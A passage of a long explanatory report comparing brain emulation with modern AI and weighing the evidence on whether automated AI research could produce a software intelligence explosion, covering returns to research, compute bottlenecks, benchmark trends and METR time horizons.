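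Some of the most accurate predictions for the mouse come from a model that doesn't use a map. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films, including 900 minutes of activity from about 67,000 neurons. The network could then predict how neurons would respond to new images, and its artificial cells responded most strongly to the same angles and positions as the real ones. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, this is a simulation, because it predicts what the neurons do without reproducing the causes. It covers only a small part of what a mouse's brain does.

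Projects that tried to model large pieces of brain without a map of their connections have had more difficulty. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland modeled 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex with 14.2 billion synapses. Since nobody had mapped the real connections, the researchers used software to place synapses where the branches of model neurons came close together, then removed enough to match the density in real tissue. The result has realistic statistics, but the wiring of any particular circuit may be wrong. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with about €1 billion, took up related goals. According to an article on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, several of Blue Brain's original goals were harder to reach than expected.

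Computing power is no longer the main difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single leading AI chip can supply, though the model would need several times more memory than the chip has. Researchers lack data on how the neurons behave. They have never recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1%. Brain tissue also scatters light, so microscopes can't see individual cells deep inside. To emulate a mammal's brain, researchers will have to infer what most of the cells do from their structure.

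Nobody knows which details a brain model could leave out. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam asks whether a simulated brain could respond to an antidepressant. Many drugs work by attaching to receptors on neurons, so they would have nothing to act on in a model without receptors. Naam also lists glial cells and the electric fields around neurons among the missing details, but says all of these may prove unimportant, just as engineers can simulate a bridge without simulating its molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues also treat the role of glia as unresolved.

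They think emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, says a human emulation is "a few decades away". A Stanford University group plans a quicker approach, training a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of new data. But The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful.

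### Are brains easier to replace than brain cells?

The slow progress of emulation bears on whether a model of a brain cell would be simpler than a model of a whole brain, a question the economist Robin Hanson asked in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells*. Emulating a brain requires a model of each type of brain cell that takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out, but the model can ignore how the cell feeds itself or fights infection. Ordinary AI requires a model that can do nearly everything useful that a whole brain does.

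Although a brain can't be simpler than the cells it contains, a replacement for the brain could be simpler than a replacement for a cell. This would require intelligence to have a much simpler solution than the one evolution found, and evolution's solution to depend on details of the cells that even a clever model can't leave out. Hanson doubted this because people do a very wide range of tasks, and doing them all might take a complicated system even if a simple one could do each. The cells in the parts of the brain that first process sights and sounds also seemed to do fairly simple jobs, so he bet that brain cells would be easier to model. The estimates for the retina suggest the opposite, because imitating its cells exactly seems to take more computing than performing an equally useful function.

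AI has since pulled far ahead of brain emulation, though Hanson may still have been right that individual cells are simple to model. The deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues needed to imitate one neuron is tiny compared with a large language model, and Shiu's model fly neurons are simpler still. Hanson assumed that simple cells would make the scanning and computing similarly easy, but researchers still have to find out how billions of those cells connect and how strongly each affects the others.

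He also wrote as if developers would have to discover the algorithms for ordinary AI themselves. The systems that succeeded are complex, but most of their complexity came from training.

Brain emulation has also received much less effort than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, while the largest cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centers. If the two had received equal effort, emulation might not look nearly as far behind.

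### Birds and aircraft

People who think that AI needn't copy the brain often point to aircraft, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. The history partly supports them. The Wright brothers watched how soaring birds twist their wing tips to keep their balance, and used the idea to control their aircraft. But they chose the shape of their wings by testing about 200 models in a wind tunnel. They needed a few principles and many experiments, but didn't need to understand the biology of feathers. Within decades, aircraft flew faster and carried more than any bird.

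Engineers reproduced birds' ability to fly, but no airliner can land on a twig, find its own fuel or lay an egg. Intelligence is also a collection of abilities, so a machine might far exceed people at some of them and still lack others. The comparison with aircraft doesn't show which of these abilities a machine could have without reproducing the brain's complexity.

The aircraft analogy also overstates how well AI developers understand their systems. Aircraft designers can explain why a wing produces lift, but nobody can explain in detail how a large trained network arrives at a proof. Training resembles breeding animals more than designing aircraft, because a breeder can select for a result without knowing how the body produces it. This makes AI an even clearer exception to Allen and Greaves's rule that understanding has to come first.

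### What AI has achieved without a brain-like design

Mathematics is a good test because people have long considered it one of the highest forms of human reasoning, and because a computer can check a proof line by line.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, as described in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). The problem concerns operators, which are rules that transform one vector into another. When a globe spins, for example, the points on its axis stay where they are, so the rotation maps the axis onto itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases of the zero vector alone and the whole space. An internal Anthropic model constructed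 an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. The paper is five pages long, and the proof has passed computer checks.

A week earlier, OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. With the method taught in schools, multiplying two tables of numbers takes 2³, or eight, times as much work when their width and height double. Mathematicians had gradually lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the new proof establishes that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For very large tables, doubling the width and height therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the AI can't simply have repeated the prevailing opinion.

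Specialists have found original ideas in some of these proofs. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers can't efficiently improve on the standard approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction.

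The companies don't publish the full designs of their newest models, but the published models of this type consist of layers of simple artificial neurons and a mechanism for weighing some parts of a text more heavily than others. They don't model dendrites, glial cells or the chemistry of synapses. The results therefore refute the claim that a machine has to resemble a brain to do human-level work in a field. At least in mathematics, they also refute Allen and Greaves's claim that such work would have to wait for a deep science of cognition.

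Mathematics suits this kind of AI unusually well. Software can check whether a proof is correct, so developers can reward correct proofs during training and let a system make thousands of attempts at a hard problem. Training is harder in fields where nobody can tell quickly whether an answer is right. The models also learned from centuries of mathematics that human brains produced, so their success isn't evidence that a network could have invented the subject from scratch.

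### What brains still do better

Vision is the clearest weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if a model got it right consistently across repeated attempts and slightly different versions, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual questions than with text.

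Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Small error rates also add up quickly, and a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get five questions in a row right only 86% of the time. Still, people seldom fail at such simple perception, and it is odd that systems able to solve famous mathematics problems fail at it.

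The cause may be the training or the image input rather than a lack of biological detail. Developers train these models mostly on text, and a model often receives an image as a limited number of patches, which can lose small details. Better training or sharper images might solve the problem without any change to the artificial neurons.

People also learn from much less data. Meta used roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B. Training takes about six operations per adjustable number in the model for each fragment of text, so Meta's total corresponds to about 16 trillion fragments, most of them a word or part of one. A person who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 150 million in 20 years, tens of thousands of times fewer. This comparison favors people a little, because the model learned many languages and most academic subjects, while people also learn by seeing and touching things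 and start with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. But no developer has yet trained a capable general-purpose model from scratch on as few words as a child hears.

The difference in energy is also large. At 40% of their peak speed, the 16,000 chips that trained the Llama model would have needed about 70 days and, at 27 megawatts, roughly 47 gigawatt-hours. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 5 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years, some 9,000 times less. However, Meta can copy the trained model as often as it likes, while every child has to learn from the start. If 9,000 copies each replaced 30 years of human learning, the energy used would be about equal, not counting the electricity needed to run the copies.

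Any of these advantages might depend on mechanisms that AI lacks, and memory is perhaps the most plausible candidate. The adjustable numbers in most language models stay fixed after training, so a model loses what it picks up in a conversation unless someone stores the text or trains the model again. Brains keep learning, and the astrocytes that Dewa and colleagues studied seem to help determine which experiences the brain keeps. If machines need something similar, engineers could write a rule that marks recent experiences and strengthens those that recur, without simulating astrocytes.

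Experiments could show whether an AI model's weakness comes from a missing mechanism or from too little training. If models make steadily fewer mistakes on vision tasks as developers add images and computing, they probably don't need a new mechanism. If the errors stop falling, then drop sharply when someone adds a feature of real neurons to a network of the same size, that feature would be a good candidate for the missing mechanism.

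## Could AI progress speed itself up without ever more computing?

AI progress could possibly speed itself up without ever more computing, but the evidence is too weak to say how likely this is. If AI systems took over AI research, they could keep improving software with the same number of chips. Progress would speed up if each improvement helped research more than the loss of easy discoveries slowed it. Most estimates slightly favor acceleration, but they are very uncertain and barely account for the chips that researchers need for experiments. If more thinking can't replace experiments, a stall in computing would also stop the acceleration.

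### How AI could improve on the same chips

Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require machines to build new hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop that runs through software alone:

1. AI systems do AI research. They write code, run experiments and propose new methods.
2. Their discoveries raise software efficiency, so a developer gets more out of each chip.
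3. The developer uses the gain to run more AI researchers, to run them faster, or to train better ones.
4. The improved workforce makes the next discoveries.

A developer can use a better model for research almost immediately, without waiting for new chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least several million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

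### Faster thinking and better thinking

More efficient software can make AIs that do research faster and more numerous, or more intelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, treats these as separate kinds of explosion. If a computer ran a simulated society at twice the speed, its members would get everything done in half the time, but they would notice no change and be no more intelligent.

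One well-known argument for a singularity relies only on computers getting faster. Hutter credits it to Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of research, and that AI does the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

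This argument assumes that every doubling is equally hard, and that chip factories speed up along with the researchers. If AI speeds up its own progress through software alone, it doesn't depend on factories, but discoveries may still get harder to make.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubted in 2016 that speed would help much, because a dog that thought faster still couldn't play chess. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) replies that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, and that an Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognize live speech but could do so if it ran faster. The processor is the better example, but extra speed gives it a new ability only because the right program already exists.

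The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that if people can build an AI that designs a slightly more intelligent AI, and that one can do the same, then after enough generations the result will be far more intelligent than any person. Yampolskiy notes that the argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation.

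Walsh objects that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's own intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. But he accepts that nobody knows how much improvement is possible, and calls the objection probably Walsh's strongest.

Economists usually treat better researchers as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is strange, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

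### When would progress accelerate?

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. For AI, it says that software efficiency grows at this rate:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency and R is research effort. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder discoveries become as software improves.

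If people do the research and their number stays fixed, R is constant, and growth slows as A rises. If AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A doubles the AI workforce, so R grows in step with A. The formula then becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β by their ratio, r = λ / β, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

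For example, if λ = 1 and r = 1.2, β is about 0.83. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.17, or 1.12, so the next doubling takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7 instead, β is about 1.43 and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before.

These small differences add up quickly. In the table, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year.

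| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 34 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 2.2 years |

At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency in less than six years. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall below 1 at some point. The model can therefore describe the start of an explosion but not how far it would go.

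Solomonoff's argument is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is zero. In this case, discoveries never get harder, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

### How fast is software improving?

Researchers measure software progress by how much less computing a developer needs to reach the same result. Anson Ho and other researchers found that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for training halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

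An AI workforce also depends on what models cost to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined language model prices from April 2024 to late 2025 with the models' scores on tests of science, mathematics and programming. For leading models, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year from software.

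The rates behind this average vary widely. On a test of graduate-level science, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The programming data were too sparse to rule out no progress. The total cost of running the tests stayed level or rose because newer models are often larger and reason for longer.

A more serious problem is that if chips stopped improving, gains in efficiency might slow too. In another 2025 study, Gundlach's group retrained older types of language model with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to the largest systems. According to Tadepalli, the group could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes that help more as models grow. Only a 2.6-fold gain, about 9% a year, did not depend on scale.

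Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an extreme example to show why this matters. Suppose that an AI's capability is:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the level of the software. While A is smaller than T, better software raises capability. Once A exceeds T, better software doesn't raise capability further until the developer gets more chips. If AI software works like this, automating research would make capability jump and then stop rising.

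But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large systems because their companies kept building larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on the chips they had. The rate at which they found such methods in the past may therefore be a poor guide to what they would find if they searched hard for them.

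### Are the returns to research high enough?

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the returns to research are simply:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their continuous growth rates is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

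Other researchers have estimated r from longer records of several kinds of software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4 in 2025. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put it at 1.2. Ege Erdil and others found a lower value in 2024 from the history of chess programs, while Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found higher values for Epoch AI. The table follows Tadepalli's comparison.

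| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and others | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the price of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

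Most of the central values are above 1, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates share data. The papers by Davidson and Houlden and by Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on the same set of 2024 estimates. Ho and Whitfill themselves warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are "shakier than most people realize".

Some estimates may also be too high. Tadepalli measures research effort by counting staff, but the researchers also had more chips for their experiments every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing a model went on researchers' pay, and another that the world's AI computing grows 3.3-fold a year. If research effort is a third staff and two-thirds computing, it has grown about 3-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and Tadepalli's r falls from 1.07 to 0.85, a level at which progress would fade.

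Chan and colleagues assume r is between 1.2 and 1.9 and calculate that, if nothing else got in the way, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In the simple model used for the doubling times above, that speedup would take two years at r = 1.9 and more than five at r = 1.2. Their figure probably also includes an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the work.

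This assumes that AI already does all the research. While people still do part of it, the strength of the loop also depends on how much a better model raises research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the recent gain at about 9%, which is not yet enough.

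### Would the loop run out of experiments?

AI researchers have to train models to see which ideas work, and that takes chips. If the number of chips stops growing, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. According to Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Epoch AI argued that if research needs both insight and experiments, any acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute".

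How serious this is depends on whether labor can substitute for computing. A researcher with few chips might plan experiments more carefully, run smaller ones or choose more promising ideas. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use σ% more computing per worker, so a large σ means the two are easy to exchange.

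Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies for a loop on fixed chips:

- If σ is above 1, labor and computing are substitutes. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, as in the standard model.
- If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labor's share of research is above 1. With a share of one-third, r would have to exceed 3.
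- If σ is below 1, labor and computing are complements. A fixed supply of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, and progress accelerates only if discoveries get easier over time.

Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that discoveries get easier, since human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

They then tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Their first model gives σ = 2.58, which means computing and labor are good substitutes.

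Their second model counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs, instead of the amount of computing. Because those runs grew so fast, each experiment became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. This model gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

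The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work in large models. A fixed stock of chips could still run many experiments. At 40% of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about nine hours, or nearly 1,000 a year, but only about 38 runs a year the size of Grok 4's.

The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had just 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A mistaken ratio would not matter if the true one never changed, but if it did change, both of Whitfill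 and Wu's results could be wrong, especially the second.

One reply to the objection is that AI might get better at learning from small experiments. Researchers already predict how some methods will perform in large models by testing them in very small ones. If AI kept improving at this, the same chips would run a growing number of useful experiments. But Chan and colleagues point out that small tests may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale, and they call the evidence mixed.

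Another reply is that a bottleneck might still leave room for a great deal of progress. Davidson considers a common formula in which σ is about 0.83, so labor and computing are mild complements. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If labor and computing start out equally important, the limit depends very strongly on σ:

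| σ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

Suppose research effort jumps to 30 times its present level and stays there, with λ = 1 and β = 0.83 as before. A year of progress would at first take only 12 days, but progress would then slow rather than run away. The growth rate of software efficiency would return to today's level when A^0.83 reached 30, by which time software would be about 60 times as efficient. If efficiency now triples each year, this would take a little over one year, instead of nearly four at today's rate.

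Companies could settle much of this by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so a company could run the experiment with AI labor instead of people, or ask its managers what they could do with twice the staff or twice the chips.

### What if AI can do only part of the research?

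Research consists of many tasks, and speeding up some makes the others more important. If AI writes code instantly but people still have to choose which ideas to pursue, progress can go only as fast as people make those choices.

If AI can do 90% of the work and no task can substitute for another, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 10% and finish it ten times as fast. Research then speeds up at most tenfold, even with unlimited AI labor. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, the limit is higher, and it would be about 370-fold under Tadepalli's main assumption about how easily they can.

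In Tadepalli's model, AI therefore has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or the tasks people still do will hold back progress. It also has to become more efficient at the tasks it already does. Otherwise, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, which leaves less AI labor for each.

Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI is taking over tasks using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023, that length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people, and attributes a little under half of the increase to software.

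On these figures, the returns for new abilities are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while those for efficiency are the 1.07 in the table, barely above it. Tadepalli then drew random values from the range of published evidence 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor to give a precise one. His firmer result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws.

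The model leaves out the computing that experiments need, so the real obstacles may be greater. It also assumes that AI never takes over every task, and it omits the possibility of an AI with much better judgment than any human researcher, which could make an explosion more likely.

### Diminishing returns and limits to intelligence

Walsh expected an AI to make easy improvements first and then run into difficulties. It might improve itself forever and still never pass a certain level, much as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking steps can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

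He is right about the mathematics, but his example gives little support for an explosion, because the first million terms of his series add up to only about 14. Progress with no upper limit can still be extremely slow, so the important question is whether AI's ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. The estimates of r are attempts to answer that question.

Other industries give some reason for pessimism. In fields from agriculture to computer hardware, companies and governments have needed ever more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. AI developers have also used up some easy gains. For example, they can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and they have already corrected an imbalance between the size of models and the amount of data used to train them.

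Some parts of AI software are also much closer to their limits than others. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the code that controls a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's potential, it can improve only twofold. They also consider a system with two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing. If AI can improve only one step, even eliminating all of that step's computing would only double the system's efficiency. They expect AI research to go through "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until an unimproved step holds it back.

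Walsh also argued that intelligence itself has limits. Physics limits how fast any computer can run, and some problems can't be solved by any general method, however intelligent the solver. Yampolskiy accepts this but thinks the limits may be too far away to matter. A machine doesn't have to solve impossible problems to be far more intelligent than people, and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

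Nobody has good measurements of how much more efficient AI software could become, but human learning gives a clue. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a person learns for 30 years on about a five-hundredth of the computing that xAI used to train Grok 4. Evolution did some of the learning in advance, but this still suggests that a learning system can be far more efficient than today's AI. At Dettmers's much higher estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s, however, the brain would perform about 10³⁰ operations in 30 years, far more than Grok 4's training required. A more complex brain would therefore weaken one of the best reasons to think that AI software can still improve a lot.

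### Chip factories and other slow work

Even if AI designed better chips in an afternoon, manufacturers would need years to build the factories and produce the chips in quantity. This is a good objection to intelligence explosions that depend on hardware, such as the one in Solomonoff's argument, but a loop in which AI improves its own software can start without new factories.

Training time can also slow software progress. Large training runs can take three months or more, so if each generation of AI needed a new run, there would be at most about four generations a year. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding methods that need shorter runs. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far these approaches can go.

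Training data could be another bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI can instead learn from its own attempts once they have been checked, and it can test many ideas in AI research the same way. But in biology, it may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover.

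The loop could therefore speed up some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely near-term acceleration is a narrow one, in work that a computer can check quickly. AI might become extraordinarily good at mathematics and at improving its own code while making only ordinary progress at messier work. That would fall short of the singularity Vinge described, unless one of the AI's discoveries, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, carried over to everything else.

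A slower feedback loop could also run through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips to develop still more capable AI. In 2026, Davidson and three economists found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. The loop could run only as fast as factories and power plants allowed, so it would probably take years to build up. It would also need continued growth in computing, which a stall would end.

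People might also decide to stop the loop. Hutter agrees with Chalmers that this is the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, though he doesn't think it very likely. If the central estimate in Tadepalli's model is correct, anything that lowered the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

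## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at some companies, but the evidence doesn't yet show an intelligence explosion. The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI and how much to extra computing power or a new training method. Across the industry, progress has been fast but fairly steady.

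### What an explosion would look like in the data

In an intelligence explosion driven by software, AI progress would keep getting faster even if a company's computing and staff stayed the same. Fast progress alone doesn't qualify, since steady growth can also be fast. A single jump in the rate doesn't qualify either, because a company might adopt a better training method once and then improve steadily at the new rate. If progress speeds up only because the company is buying more chips, the speedup would end if computing stalled.

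No leading developer has held its computing and staff fixed, so nobody can directly observe AI's effect on the pace of progress. Researchers have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and their answers depend on how they model it. If discoveries are getting harder, even a great deal of help from AI might only keep progress from slowing down.

### Why more code is weak evidence

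Companies often report how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots first produced short snippets for people to copy, and agents later wrote entire files. Anthropic says its code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026.

Research output has risen by less than that, because writing code is only part of the job. In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa estimates the effect with a standard economic formula. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, and now produce M times as much of it, their total output rises by a factor of:

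M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, this gives 2.8. The formula assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Suppose research always needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instant, researchers who had spent half their time on it could only double their research, which would take only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code suggests either that code can replace some of the other work or that much of the new code is less valuable. One reader of Kwa's note described using AI to test more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

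Spending on AI is even weaker evidence. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Nothing else about AI progress has doubled at that pace, so much of the extra use must bring small returns.

### A steady rise in benchmark scores

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models over several years. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI estimates a rate of 6 points a year for models without this ability.

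The change fits a one-time improvement in training better than an explosion, because the best score has followed a straight line ever since. If AI had been increasingly speeding up the whole industry, the line should have begun to curve upward. But the index has no natural unit, so equal steps may not be equally difficult. If each point takes more research than the last, research effort could have increased greatly even though the line stayed straight.

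Computing power also grew very quickly over the same period, so the index can't show how fast models would have improved on a fixed supply of chips.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's measure of task length is easier to interpret. METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of completing a task, usually in software, to the time a skilled person needs for it. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

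OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that by November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from GPT-5's level to 40 hours in 15 months, which matches the reported working week.

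This is extremely fast growth, but a constant doubling time doesn't show that AI is causing it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that computing also grew at a constant exponential rate from 2019 to 2025. It describes a model in which more computing improves AI both directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, by helping researchers find better algorithms. In this model, the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of computing, so a slowdown in computing would also slow time horizons. The model shows that the past trend can be explained without a software-only explosion, but it isn't evidence against one, because its assumptions rule one out.

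The latest doubling time is a little shorter than the 131 days that METR's earlier data gave for the period since 2023. But METR changed the tasks in between, so it would be risky to treat the difference as acceleration. METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the old tasks.

A time horizon of one week also doesn't mean that AI can do a week of anybody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. The tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. AI agents do worse on messier work, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

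In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added tasks that depend on judgment. They asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So for now, people still have to choose which research is worth doing.

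Companies' own data point the same way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's measurements. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than a test. The growth rate is stronger evidence, since task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts.

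Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Controlled trials with programmers

The most direct way to test whether AI makes people faster is to let them use it only on randomly chosen tasks. Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took 56% less time.

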